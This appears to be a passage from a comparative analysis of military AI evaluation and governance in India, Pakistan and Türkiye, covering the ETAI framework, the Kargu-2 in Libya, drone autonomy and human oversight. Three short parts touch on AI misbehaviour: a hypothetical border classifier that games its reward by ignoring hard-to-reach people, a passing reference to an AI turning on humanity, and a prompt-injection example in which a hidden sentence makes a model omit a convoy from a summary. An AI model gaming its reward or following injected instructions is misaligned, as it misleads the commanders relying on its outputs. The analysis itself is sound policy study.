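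Outsiders cannot tell how strict the evaluations are. There are no widely known public results for any named system, no published pass mark and no public rule barring systems that fail from service. The European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 02 Trustworthiness Properties* is more specific. It defines properties such as reproducibility and explains how to measure them, for instance by the standard deviation of repeated results. Such a test can show that a supplier's system falls short, though a good score wouldn't prove that a weapon is safe.

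Even the framework's status has been unclear. In India's *UNSG Submission*, its 2025 reply to the UN request for views on military AI, the government wrote that it "is developing" the framework, months after Chauhan launched it. In October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that India "has developed" it, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. DRDO may have finished the document in 2024 but not the arrangements for using it, or the diplomats may have been working from an old draft.

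### A border camera under the five principles

Suppose the army installs cameras along a mountainous stretch of the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. Software classifies each moving figure as an armed intruder, a civilian or an animal, and the army sends a patrol when an alarm sounds. Checking the system against ETAI's five headings alone would reveal many potential problems, though the detailed criteria may require more than the headings suggest.

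Evaluators would check reliability by running the software on labelled footage from the same valley and counting its errors, which would expose most malfunctions. They would check robustness by repeating the test with snow, fog and darkness, but this works only for conditions that someone thinks to include.

Fairness may sound like a civilian concern, but it matters here too. Imagine that 10,000 civilians pass the cameras one winter. Of these, 9,000 are villagers and 1,000 are nomadic herders, who carry long staffs. The software mistakes 2% of the villagers and 20% of the herders for armed intruders, so the number of false alarms is

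9,000 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.20 = 380.

The average error rate is 3.8%, which an evaluator might accept. But the herders are a tenth of the passers-by and account for more than half of the false alarms. In spring, when the herders move to higher pastures, 5,000 of them and 5,000 villagers might pass. The same software would then raise 1,100 false alarms, an error rate of 11%. An evaluator could have predicted this by comparing the two groups in winter, so a test of fairness can also reveal a lack of robustness.

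Under safety and security, engineers would try to fool the camera with patterned cloth or slip wrong labels into its training data. They would also check that a camera with a frozen lens reports a blocked view rather than no movement. Transparency would require the system to record which image set off an alarm and which version of the software was running. Privacy would limit how long the army keeps pictures of villagers. This limit would protect the villagers but prevent few technical failures, and it could lead the army to delete footage that an investigator needs to explain a false alarm.

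None of the five headings covers the soldier who receives the alarm. A patrol leader can have a full explanation on the screen and never read it. To measure automation bias, evaluators would have to test soldiers and software together, for example by inserting known false alarms and counting how many the soldiers reject. India told the UN that human judgement and oversight are essential, but it did not make them a sixth principle.

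Evaluators could also miss misalignment. Suppose the developers rewarded the software for every alarm that a patrol confirmed. It might learn to report people on the main path, whom patrols reach in time, and to ignore those in remote gullies, who are gone before anyone arrives. It would do this consistently, in all weather and for both villagers and herders. Evaluators would notice only if they compared what the developers had rewarded with what the army wanted, or had another way to count the people in the gullies.

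*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how to tell whether military AI is ready for use, warns that without strong governance a system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later. On the Line of Control, a new enemy uniform or a replacement camera lens might be enough to cause this. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for retesting the cameras and have the authority to switch them off. The paper also recommends checking whether the contract gives the military the rights it needs over performance and data, so that it does not end up with a model it can neither inspect nor update.

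### Officers and institutes

Indian writers disagree about whether such safeguards help soldiers or hinder them, and Brigadier Pawan Bhardwaj argues both. The United Service Institution of India, a military think tank in New Delhi, published his monograph *Chinese and Russian Military Artificial Intelligence*, on what India can learn from these two larger users of military AI. Bhardwaj (2024) chose China and Russia because, like India, they have long land borders and diverse populations and mostly prepare to fight near home.

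He starts from the premise that AI "can deliver accurately and consistently", and much of the book is a catalogue of robots. He reports that sensors on Russian ground robots in Syria did not give their remote operators a complete picture of the battlefield, but he treats Syria mainly as proof that the robots work. He also describes RYAN, a Soviet computer model of the 1980s that would suggest a pre-emptive nuclear strike if the strategic balance tilted too far. He mentions RYAN because it made it easier for Russia to accept AI in command, and he does not discuss what would have happened if the model had been wrong. His account of Burenok, taken from Fink's review, includes the Russian general's list of uses for AI but not his warning about machines that change their own algorithms.

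Bhardwaj objects that India's National AI Mission, a government programme that includes work on safe and trusted AI, represents the Defence Ministry only through DRDO and leaves out the departments closer to the users. He wants users to help define ethical standards and take part in every stage of design. This is sensible because soldiers know which of a system's mistakes would get people killed. He also writes that once a country has decided to build an AI tool, further constraints "will render it less useful in battle", but two paragraphs later he says that building ethics into military AI reduces operational failures.

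Both statements can be true of different constraints. A drone confined to a ten-kilometre box is useless against a target eleven kilometres away, but it also cannot stray into Pakistan. Bhardwaj does not say which constraints he would drop.

R. Gowri, a research associate at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS), is more worried about enforcement. The Defence Ministry has set up a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency to guide the three services and help them adopt AI. But *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025), which CAPSS posted in July 2026, finds that India still lacks explicit, enforceable regulation of defence AI. The armed forces rely on internal practice, and there is no statutory penalty for ignoring it. Gowri also complains of late hardware deliveries, shortages of money and skilled people, and organisations that each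 build AI on their own.

India could give ETAI some force without a new law. Gowri notes that the Defence Acquisition Procedure, the ministry's rules for buying equipment, already covers AI projects. If the ministry made an independent ETAI evaluation a condition of purchase, a supplier that failed it would lose the sale.

Gowri's technical advice is mostly about security. It includes using cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. Hashes reveal tampering after an official has approved the data, but not whether someone had already labelled a herder as an intruder.

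Gowri expects human control to loosen in stages. At first, people check the software's outputs and correct them. As accuracy improves, they only supervise and step in when necessary. Eventually, "with sufficient confidence" in performance and safety, the system can run with minimal human intervention. Gowri does not say how much confidence is sufficient. Gowri takes these stages from an article on a business technology site about managing company data, where a mistake damages a database. Gowri does call for repeated assessment after deployment, which would be even more necessary when nobody is watching each decision.

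Pubby (2026) reports in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* that the joint headquarters of the three services drew up an AI policy that formally embraces lethal autonomous weapons and drone swarms while retaining "meaningful human oversight". Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal described a stricter human role in a keynote speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*. He said that people must make the key decisions, and that the forces must train personnel properly and test AI weapons in real battlefield conditions. He also wanted to turn "black boxes" into "glass boxes". Realistic tests would address the main weakness of laboratory evaluation, but a test in actual combat would come too late to protect the people in the first battle.

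When Indian institutes write about automation bias, their examples tend to come from other countries' wars. CAPSS's *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* discusses Maven, an American system that reportedly generated 3,000 targeting options a day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock. The article attributes the lack of meaningful review to automation bias, but at that rate even a sceptical officer would run out of time. Meghna Pradhan of the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, a think tank funded by the Defence Ministry, makes this point about the 2026 war against Iran. In *The First AI War* (2026), she warns that compressed decisions leave operators little time to cross-check the machine's output. Training can reduce automation bias, but giving operators enough time requires more reviewers or fewer targets.

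### Did Akashteer run ahead of its procedures?

Akashteer is the Indian Army's air-defence control network. It combines reports from many radars into one picture and helps commanders assign guns and missiles to incoming aircraft and drones. In *AI on the Frontline*, the American political scientist Sarah Kreps (2025) uses it as an example of AI that was fielded too soon. She writes that India deployed it in 2024 "before procedures were fully codified", which brought a short-term advantage but meant that doctrine lagged behind the technology. She discusses this in one sentence and cites no evidence.

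Checking the claim would require knowing when units began to rely on Akashteer for live decisions and when the army approved procedures for using it. No such procedures are public, and it is not publicly known whether anyone has evaluated Akashteer under ETAI, which DRDO launched the same year.

"Deployed" could also mean several things. If crews ran the network alongside their old equipment and relied only on the old equipment when deciding to fire, they could safely learn what the procedures should contain. The army already had rules on who may open fire, so the new software raises narrower questions, such as what an operator should do when the network labels an aircraft hostile and a radar crew disagrees, or when the link to headquarters fails.

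Those gaps can kill people even if the software works. Kreps recalls the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 civilians. Investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed but the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. In a similar accident in February 2019, Indian air defences shot down an Indian Air Force helicopter near Srinagar during a clash with Pakistan.

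Kreps's claim is plausible, given how quickly armies are adopting AI and how slowly they approve doctrine, but she has not shown that it is true of Akashteer. Such claims would be easier to check if, as she proposes, every AI recommendation carried a record of the time, software version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence. An investigator could then compare what the network displayed with what the procedures required the crew to do.

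She also suggests that a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, while medium confidence would require human review. This is risky in South Asia because a network trained mostly on peacetime traffic may assign high confidence to a wrong identification when an object is unlike anything in its training data, and the neighbouring country has nuclear weapons.

### Rules for uses, not for technology

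In its eleven-paragraph submission to the UN, India supports collective efforts to "appropriately regulate" military AI, but wants the rules to cover applications and use, "not the technology and its constituent components". It warns against stigmatising the technology and says that nobody should restrict access to it for development. It also asks that any regulation respect national jurisdiction and take account of each country's capabilities.

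There is a good argument for this. The model that recognises trucks in a drone's video can also count lorries carrying flood relief, and a rule against the model would stop both uses. Reliability also depends on use. A 5% error rate may be tolerable in software that sorts spare parts but not in software that screens people at a border, so a regulator who looks only at the model cannot tell whether it is reliable enough. India also has an interest in the outcome, because controls on foreign chips or models would hurt it until Indian companies can supply everything its armed forces need. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the forces signed an agreement with Sarvam, an Indian AI company, in October 2026 that includes work on decision support.

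The weakness of the argument is that some faults start in the components. If an attacker has poisoned a model that ten programs share, all ten inherit the fault, and separate rules on how each program is used may miss it. ETAI itself covers the technology, since it includes guidelines for developers to follow while they build a system. India could answer that it is free to inspect components at home and only objects to other countries controlling them. But it told the UN that ETAI's principles provide a foundation for discussing regulation, and states would struggle to discuss reliability or security for long without discussing data and models.

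India's submission mentions neither nuclear weapons nor escalation, but it is only about a page long, so the omission doesn't show that India ignores the danger. Sujan Chinoy, an Indian strategic expert, told the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing in September 2026 that AI leaves less time for decisions and creates new vulnerabilities, and he called for urgent global norms (Deccan Chronicle, *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment*, 2026).

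### Pakistan's list of dangers

Pakistan's reply to UNODA focuses on nuclear war. Pakistan fears that AI could help an enemy target second-strike forces, the weapons a country keeps so that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. It warns that a war could start if an early-warning system malfunctions, or if someone manipulates the system or poisons its data. As fighting accelerates to "machine speed", leaders would also have less time to calm a crisis through diplomacy.

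In its reply, Pakistan names automation bias and fears that it could lead commanders to escalate a conflict unintentionally. It also describes poor robustness, observing that AI tested in one environment with particular data may not perform reliably in a more complicated one. It expects commanders to blame the AI when something goes wrong, which would complicate war crimes investigations. Glukhov, the Russian military lawyer, had a related worry about officers who follow a machine's advice to protect themselves.

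Pakistan's proposed remedies are almost entirely international. It wants the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, to discuss three measures: a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a ban on using AI to manipulate or target nuclear command systems, and restraint in deploying AI that could initiate pre-emptive strikes. It also wants a binding protocol to the CCW against autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with IHL.

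Most of these proposals concern how armed forces use AI, so they would fit India's preference for regulating uses. The two governments differ more over how binding the rules should be. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that India has favoured a political declaration on autonomous weapons, which states would carry out through national policies.

Pakistan describes many failures but hardly mentions its own safeguards. Its sections on risk and on forums do not cover how its forces test a classifier, how many errors they accept or who can withdraw a faulty system. India names five principles but hardly describes any failures.

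### Delay as doctrine

In the interview-based study *Escalation by Algorithm, Restraint by Architecture*, Ahmed, Yaakub and Javed (2026) argue that Pakistan deliberately builds caution into its military AI. They call their theory "Systems Restrained Realism". In their view, a middle power facing a nuclear rival expects heavy punishment for mistakes that great powers can survive, so it protects itself by slowing its AI systems.

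Ahmed and colleagues interviewed fifteen people between November 2023 and February 2024 and again in May 2025. The group included senior officers in surveillance, cyber operations and command, engineers linked to state weapons programmes, university researchers and policy advisers. Each interview lasted 40 to 70 minutes. They compared the answers with UN statements, procurement documents and Defence Production Ministry yearbooks.

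Several interviewees described delay as a safeguard. A respondent from Pakistan's Artificial Intelligence Technology Centre spoke of "purposeful friction", meaning checkpoints at which the system must verify a target even if this slows an attack. Engineers set thresholds so that the software cannot authorise lethal force until a person approves. A surveillance commander said that each command has its own control rules and that "no system moves without a human signature". Pakistan has no published national doctrine on military AI, so on this account its doctrine consists of the rules written into the software and each unit's routines.

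How long a commander can wait depends on the threat. During a 30-second check, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres, while a missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 27. Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, which gave Pakistani officers a real reason to consider how long to wait and what to check.

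The interviewees give the most detail about fragile classifiers. A system trained elsewhere might treat a rifle as the sign of a fighter, but carrying a gun is a tradition in Pakistan's tribal areas. People's behaviour also changes, so a model that was accurate last year may no longer match conditions on the ground. One scientist said that "you fight your own models when they start drifting". Ahmed and colleagues report that engineers respond by calibrating classifiers with regional maps, local dialects and patterns of movement, simulating attempts to deceive them, and retraining them routinely.

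This describes a robustness problem better than anything in India's or Pakistan's UN submission. However, Ahmed and colleagues give no error rates before or after the local training, so readers cannot tell whether it works. Some of the data may not suit the task either. A defence data scientist said that political and religious sit-ins and "smart city" camera networks serve as training grounds. A crowd in Islamabad is a poor model for armed men on a mountain path. People at the sit-ins might also reasonably object to being used to train the system, so privacy would matter here, though it is of little help with India's imagined border camera.

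### Choice or lack of means

The case that Pakistan's restraint is deliberate relies heavily on those fifteen people. As precautions, Ahmed and colleagues included civilians, and they asked similar questions in different forms to detect scripted answers. But the civilians also worked on defence projects, and the researchers found many participants through referrals and trusted introductions. They heard no new themes after the thirteenth interview, but this is weaker evidence that they had captured the full range of views when colleagues recommend one another. Several interviews took place on 10 May 2025, the day India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire, when a Pakistani officer would have been unlikely to praise Indian caution or admit to Pakistani recklessness.

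The note cites an Indian document, DRDO's procurement manual, for its central claim that Pakistan has made delay a principle of its doctrine. A Pakistani yearbook for 2021–2022 is more relevant. According to the study, it describes a cautious, stepwise introduction of AI into surveillance and command and acknowledges that reliability thresholds remain unproven in Pakistan's conditions. This supports the claim that Pakistan is cautious, but not the claim that engineers have built delays into working systems.

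Ahmed and colleagues also use weak historical examples. They blame autonomous systems for deadly American strikes at Damadola in 2006, Uruzgan in 2010 and Salala in 2011, but people chose those targets, and crewed aircraft carried out the attack at Salala. Burenok made a similar mistake about American drones.

The interviewees give consistent accounts of May 2025. They say India attacked with drones, Pakistan's delay protocols held back an immediate response, and Pakistani defences shot down more than seventy drones once the attack had crossed certain thresholds. From outside, however, a software delay looks the same as a general waiting for orders or a battery short of missiles. System logs could show the cause, but the study has none.

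A sceptic would say that Pakistan praises slow weapons because it cannot afford fast, highly autonomous ones. Some of the study's own material supports this view. Ahmed and colleagues write that Pakistan's approach "keeps costs aligned with means", and the data scientist who described the sit-ins began with "if we lack data". Pakistan's diplomacy doesn't settle the question, because a ban on autonomous weapons would bind Pakistan too, but a weaker state would give up less than its richer rival.

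Limited resources don't fully explain this either. Simple autonomous drones are fairly cheap, and a poor army might well automate more to save on skilled operators. If engineers really added checkpoints to systems that could have fired sooner, they gave up speed they already had. Fear of sanctions is a plausible reason, because Pakistan suffered them over its nuclear programme. A former brigadier told the researchers that an American misclassification is a tragedy, while a Pakistani one is "a scandal that invites punishment".

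The contrast with a reckless India is overstated. Ahmed and colleagues say that India tests and deploys AI without clear guardrails, but they never mention ETAI. India's programme is large. Mondaq's *Defence Dispatch March 2026* (2026) counts more than 75 active AI projects across the services and reports that DRDO is researching lethal autonomous weapons. But India may also lack means, though nobody presents that as restraint. A Defence Ministry study from January 2025 found a gap between the country's aspirations and its capabilities. An official said that Indian manufacturers were still in the early stages of putting AI into military platforms, according to WebJosh's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India's aspirations and capabilities*.

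A system that can act quickly but that Pakistan has deliberately slowed down would be better evidence. A dated requirement for a human check, with test results from before and after engineers added the check, would strongly support Ahmed and colleagues. They would also have strong support if Pakistan bought a faster weapon from abroad and then insisted on adding its usual delays, because poverty could no longer explain the delays.

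## Türkiye: autonomy and error in the writing of a drone exporter

Countries that want armed drones but cannot build them often buy from Türkiye. Turkish forces have used Turkish drones in Syria and Iraq, and Azerbaijan used them in the 2020 Karabakh war. Turkish officers and engineers have therefore had years to watch these drones in combat. They also have a commercial reason to avoid writing about faults, because a fault described in a journal may lose the manufacturer sales.

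### What the state and its suppliers have published

Turkey (2021) set out a civilian plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, for 2021–2025, shortly before the government adopted the name Türkiye in English. The strategy warns that people are turning into "individuals stuck between algorithms", though it also presents this as an opportunity for the nation. The government is now updating the strategy. Daily Sabah's *In AI, Türkiye wants to replicate gains achieved in defense industry* lists autonomous defence systems among the areas where officials and companies want to expand. *Türkiye's 2026 AI Strategy and the Logic of Middle Power Autonomy*, from the Ankara think tank SETA, describes a government programme for 2026 that puts AI at the centre of defence planning.

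Plans like these show where money and attention will go, but an operator needs to know when to overrule a target-recognition program and whom to inform when it goes wrong. No public Turkish manual on this is widely known, though the armed forces may have a secret one.

Companies publish more. *Savunma ve Güvenlik Alanında Yenilik Yönetimi ve Yapay Zekâ Söylemleri* (Innovation Management and AI Discourses in Defence and Security), by Sarnıç, Çardak and Öcal Arslan (2026), analyses annual reports, strategy papers and public statements from five large Turkish arms makers. It appeared in March 2026 in the Journal of Defence and Security Research, which belongs to an institute of Türkiye's National Defence University. Two researchers coded the texts and compared their results. Sarnıç et al. found that the firms' writing on AI centres on autonomy, decision support, efficiency, ethics and security,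 and that these themes help the firms present themselves as legitimate institutions.

Error is not one of the five themes, although a firm could discuss it under ethics or security. Firms are also unlikely to discuss error in their annual reports. Sarnıç and colleagues chose their five firms from a list of the world's hundred largest defence companies. They did not study Baykar, which makes the Bayraktar drones, or STM, which makes the Kargu, although these are the Turkish weapons that foreigners argue about most.

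### Türkiye's reply to the UN

Türkiye also answered the General Assembly's question about military AI. Its reply, *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace*, is less than two pages long and is in UNODA's online library rather than in the printed annexes. The government starts with benefits such as early warning of terrorist attacks, more precise targeting and predicting when equipment will break. It then names bias, misuse and design flaws, and warns that erroneous decisions could lead to "mistargeting, civilian casualties, or failed operations".

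Mistargeting could result from any of the five kinds of failure, but some of the other terms are more specific. "Design flaws" covers most malfunctions. It could also cover misalignment, if engineers rewarded the wrong behaviour, but Türkiye does not mention that possibility. Türkiye lists "anti-AI systems and tactical deceits" without explaining them. The phrase probably means that an enemy may disable the software or fool it, for instance with an inflatable tank. Russia left deceptive inputs out of its lists of risks and controls.

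"Technological over-dependency" is harder to interpret. It could refer to an officer who accepts every recommendation (automation bias), a unit that can no longer navigate without its software, or a country that relies on foreign suppliers. Türkiye has had trouble with foreign suppliers. It developed its own armed drones largely because the United States and Israel were reluctant to sell it theirs.

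Türkiye doesn't mention that software may perform worse in conditions unlike those of its training. This should concern an exporter more than most, because a classifier tuned on footage from northern Syria may do badly in a customer's rainforest. Türkiye also doesn't describe a system that people cannot stop, though it insists that human control, judgement and oversight must remain central. The reply is so short that we can infer little from these omissions about what Turkish officers know.

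Türkiye's most practical suggestion is that states consider "registration systems for transparent tracing of decision-making processes". It does not specify what such a system would record, but the records could help explain errors. Suppose a drone strikes a bus that its software had labelled as an army lorry, and the record contains the camera image, the software version, the confidence score and the time at which an operator approved the strike. If the image is full of dust, the software probably lacked robustness. If someone had painted an odd pattern on the roof, an enemy may have deceived the software. If the approval came half a second after the alert, the operator cannot have checked much. Kreps proposed similar records for Indian air defence.

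Such a record would not explain why a neural network chose its label, and it would help only after the bus had been hit. A drone that returns to base can bring the record back, but one that explodes on its target would have to transmit it first, which it can't do over a jammed link. The buyer of an exported drone would normally hold the records. Türkiye could require access to them in its sales contracts, but it does not raise the subject.

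### A drone commander on the "Terminator" debate

Ufuk Sözübir commanded drone missions as a lieutenant colonel in the Gendarmerie, Türkiye's military police force. In *UAV Autonomy in Turkey and Around the World*, an article in the international affairs journal *Perceptions*, Sözübir (2021) asked how much independence armed drones should have. He observed that there were few Turkish studies of autonomous weapons, and that most came from drone manufacturers.

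He refuses to assign the Bayraktar TB2, Türkiye's best-known armed drone, a single level of autonomy, because some of its parts are more autonomous than others. The aircraft takes off, navigates and lands by itself according to fixed rules. A person steers the camera and picks the target. Once fired, the missile follows a laser spot projected by the camera system. The operator cannot switch the missile off in flight but can redirect it somewhere safer by moving the spot. This description is more useful than calling the whole drone autonomous or not, because it shows where a person can still prevent a mistake.

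Sözübir names several ways systems with more autonomy could fail, starting with errors in the code. He compares the F-22 fighter's 1.7 million lines of code with the F-35's 24.7 million and considers errors inevitable at such a size. If testing left one fault in every 10,000 lines (an invented rate), the F-22 would contain 170 faults and the F-35 about 2,470. Most would never matter, but Sözübir warns that operators and engineers may be unable to find those that do. Hackers could also exploit the code.

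Supervision is another weak point. An operator sees only what the instruments show, so stepping in helps only if they show the real problem. The machine may also act before the operator can finish the necessary checks. Sözübir doubts that AI can match a person when something unconventional happens, which is a concern about robustness.

His account of error is mostly about traditional software. A classifier can mistake a bus for a lorry even when its code has no errors, because the fault is in the examples it learned from, so engineers would not find it by searching all 24.7 million lines.

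His tone changes when he discusses Türkiye's own drones. He calls the Bayraktars "impeccably reliable and accountable" and writes that their autonomous functions prevent them from doing harm even when the operator loses contact. The only relevant figure he gives is more than 300,000 flight hours. He doesn't say how many failures occurred in that time, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

Sözübir also mentions that operators can take over with a joystick and throttle in extreme conditions for which the designers did not prepare the aircraft, and that "in many cases" this has turned out badly. This fits poorly with perfect reliability. It is also rare operational evidence from Türkiye, and it matters because many governments rely on human intervention as their safeguard. Operators who have watched the aircraft fly itself for months may have little practice when they have to take over.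 But Sözübir does not say how many cases there were, what happened in them, or whether the aircraft would have crashed anyway.

The article discusses the Akıncı, a larger Bayraktar drone that Baykar wants to arm with air-to-air missiles. A fighter pilot sees the enemy directly, while the drone's operator sees a delayed picture and may lose the link. Sözübir calls losing the link an unacceptable risk and reports that Baykar's answer is to let the aircraft act autonomously in certain combat situations.

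Making a drone more robust against jamming can also make it harder to control, even if nothing malfunctions. A drone that flies home when an enemy jams it abandons its mission but stays within human limits, while one that fights on completes the mission but can't be called back. Strict limits on area and time would reduce the danger, but Sözübir does not propose any for the Akıncı.

The film villain in Sözübir's title is a computer network that decides humanity is a threat and turns on it, an extreme case of misalignment. He thinks this kind of autonomy is unlikely in the short term. In his conclusion, he warns instead that machines without conscience or mercy will use whatever autonomy they have to win for their own side. He assumes these machines will pursue their side's goals and does not consider that they might pursue the wrong ones.

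Most of the theory comes from American work, such as Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. The Turkish material comes mostly from Baykar's website, accounts of operations in Syria and what appears to be the writer's own experience.

### Faster machines and human decisions

Çağlar Kurç (2024) sees a similar tension across the Turkish programme in *Geleceğin Savaşını Etkinleştiren Teknoloji* (Enabling Technology of Future Warfare), the chapter on Türkiye in the 25-country survey *The Very Long Game*. Kurç writes that Türkiye has prioritised drones in its AI development since 2011 and now wants swarms. Kurç expects people to remain critical to decisions for the foreseeable future, but finds that Türkiye's speed in developing and fielding autonomous systems makes it harder to combine people and machines well. Türkiye hopes AI will ease this difficulty by helping people decide faster.

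Swarms show why that hope may be optimistic. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each sends a request to attack once a minute. The operator has three seconds for each request. If checking the image properly takes 30 seconds, the operator can supervise only two drones. Software could sort the requests and put the clearest ones first, but then the operator would rely on it to identify which ones are clear. The army could also hire nine more operators, which would cancel much of the saving, or let one person approve attacks in batches.

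Kurç's account is about Turkish policy and draws on Turkish developments, but it concerns a general difficulty rather than a documented failure of a Turkish system.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with rotors and an explosive charge, has become a standard example in the worldwide debate about autonomous killing. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it has a target and then flies into the target.

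In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, reported on the previous year's fighting. Forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli had been pursuing Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The Panel wrote that armed drones, or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, had hunted down and remotely engaged the troops and their supply convoys. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

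The Panel described what the weapons could do without a link to an operator, but did not say whether any particular Kargu-2 had attacked that way. It identified nobody whom a drone had killed without an operator's decision. Its report therefore does not establish what many newspapers concluded, that a machine had hunted people on its own for the first time.

STM rejected the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

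Both statements could be true, because pressing a button can mean different things. An operator might choose a vehicle on the screen and press the button to make the Kargu follow it, even if the link fails. Or the operator might press the button to send the drone into an area to attack any military vehicle it recognises, in which case the drone selects the target. The Panel's word "find" suggests the second case, while STM's reply suggests the first.

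Wreckage can prove that the weapon reached Libya, but not who or what selected its target. To establish that, an investigator would need the mission settings, the software version and a record of the link during an attack. Türkiye's proposed registration system could preserve this information if the drone transmitted it before exploding. Nobody has published such records for Libya, so it remains unproven whether a Kargu-2 chose a human target there.

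It is also unknown how well the Kargu's software would have distinguished a soldier from a civilian. A wrong choice might have resulted from a malfunction or from training on unsuitable images. If the software had correctly carried out a badly chosen order, the people who sent the drone would have been at fault. The argument over who launched the attack has drawn attention away from how accurate the software was.

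Turkish authors could have contributed a great deal to this dispute, but the best-placed ones did not join it. Sözübir submitted his article in May 2021, two months after the UN report, and *Perceptions* accepted it in October. He mentions the Kargu once, as one of the smaller systems in Türkiye's growing fleet, and does not mention Libya. Yet he concludes that drones have so far used their weapons "under the strict supervision of a human mind", which is the point in dispute. As a serving officer, he may have had good reasons to avoid the subject, and his article deals mainly with larger drones. In 2022 Glukhov, the Russian military lawyer, did cite Turkish drones in Libya. Other Turkish writers may also have discussed the case, so Sözübir's article should not be taken to represent them all.

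### Beck's boomerang

Erdal Bayar, who teaches at Van Yüzüncü Yıl University in eastern Türkiye, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that killer robots could become a reality in the medium term if technology continues at its present pace. He does not mention the Kargu-2 or any other Turkish weapon, although the UN Panel had written four years earlier as if killer robots were already in use.

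His framework comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that older societies mainly feared natural disasters, while modern ones produce their own dangers, such as nuclear accidents. These dangers cross borders, and the institutions that created them struggle to predict or control them. They can also return like a boomerang to those who produced or profited from them.

Bayar applies this to weapons that leave people out of the decision. He expects irreversible errors when a battle changes suddenly. He doubts that a machine can tell fighters from civilians in a city or a guerrilla war, where uniforms and other signs are unclear. It would have even more trouble deciding whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, since that requires judgement as well as recognition. Bayar does not say how often any real system makes such mistakes.

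Bayar gives most attention to who would answer for them. He finds much the same gap as Glukhov, in that neither the developer nor a commander without meaningful control would be responsible. He adds that a manufacturer might be liable for hiding a known defect. But he notes that hundreds of programmers may have worked on the software, and that the weapon may "go beyond the algorithmic order created by the software developer".

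The phrase about going beyond the developer's order comes close to describing misalignment or loss of control, but Bayar uses it to argue that nobody is liable and doesn't ask how engineers could prevent it. His conclusion about commanders also goes too far, because a court could judge a commander's decision to send out a weapon knowing that nobody can control it. The clear definitions of ultimate responsibility that Türkiye requested would help, because they could require someone to accept that responsibility before the weapon is launched.

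Bayar relies mostly on English-language books and reports about autonomous weapons, but several of his legal arguments come from Turkish authors. His argument about software developers rests on a Turkish book about liability for self-driving vehicles. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but autonomous weapons, unlike civilian cars, face enemies who try to make them misread their surroundings.

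His only data about Türkiye come from opinion polls by the research company Ipsos. In a survey from the end of 2018, 78% of Turkish respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons, the highest share among the 26 countries surveyed. In a poll of 28 countries published in 2021, the share was 73%, second to Sweden's 76%. Support was highest in India both times, at 50% and then 56%. The Turkish figures are striking in a country so proud of its drones, but they do not show that Turks reject the TB2, because the questions concerned fully autonomous weapons and a person chooses the TB2's targets.

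Beck's boomerang would have suited an article about a drone exporter well, but Bayar leaves out three risks of exporting drones. A buyer might resell a Turkish drone, or an enemy might capture one, study its software and use it against Turkish soldiers. Every drone sold would also carry any fault common to all copies, so an error that Turkish engineers overlooked could kill people in a war that Türkiye isn't involved in.

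### Drones ahead of ideas

The Turkish analysts Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir (2018) complained in *The Rising Drone Power*, a report for the Istanbul think tank EDAM, that their country was better at building drones than at developing ideas about them. Soldiers gave the arms industry good feedback from the battlefield, they wrote, but Turkish experts did not supply "world-class conceptual inputs". They contrasted this with the United States, which was building drones and shaping the ideas and literature about them at the same time.

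They praised the Kargu's potential for use in swarms and wanted more investment in loitering munitions, partly because Azerbaijan had used Israeli ones effectively in 2016. But they also asked whether leaders would go to war more readily if robots were lost instead of soldiers, and noted that drones could help terrorists deliver chemical or biological weapons.

They wanted a national AI strategy and a separate strategy for robotic warfare. They also proposed a research centre, perhaps at the National Defence University, which would run simulations and war games and have a branch for law and military ethics. They argued for simulation on the grounds that nobody can afford to test every new product in the real world. Simulation could expose many failures cheaply, provided that its designers include the unusual conditions that cause them.

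Part of this has happened. Türkiye published its national strategy in 2021, and the university's institute now has a journal that prints work on defence AI. Sakarya University's *Artificial Intelligence Academic Thesis Program (SAYZEKATP)* describes a scheme in which the Council of Higher Education and the state's defence procurement agency encourage students to write theses on AI for the defence industry. The scheme took its first applications in 2024–2025. Kasapoğlu has continued to write for readers abroad. *Turkey's emerging and disruptive technologies capacity and NATO* (Kasapoğlu and Özkaraşahin, 2024), an Atlantic Council brief, assesses the prospects and limitations of Turkish defence technology.

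The thesis scheme may not produce more writing about failure, because it exists mainly to supply the industry with qualified workers. A public strategy for robotic warfare might have settled questions such as what a jammed drone should do, but none is widely known yet. Some of the sharper warnings come from outside the armed forces. Daily Sabah describes a report by the Turkish Intelligence Academy which warns that institutions are adopting AI faster than they are learning to oversee and secure it. The report names prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. For example, a sentence hidden in a captured document might make a model leave a convoy out of an intelligence summary. The warning covers public institutions, companies and critical infrastructure rather than weapons, but an intelligence headquarters that uses language models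 would have the same weakness.

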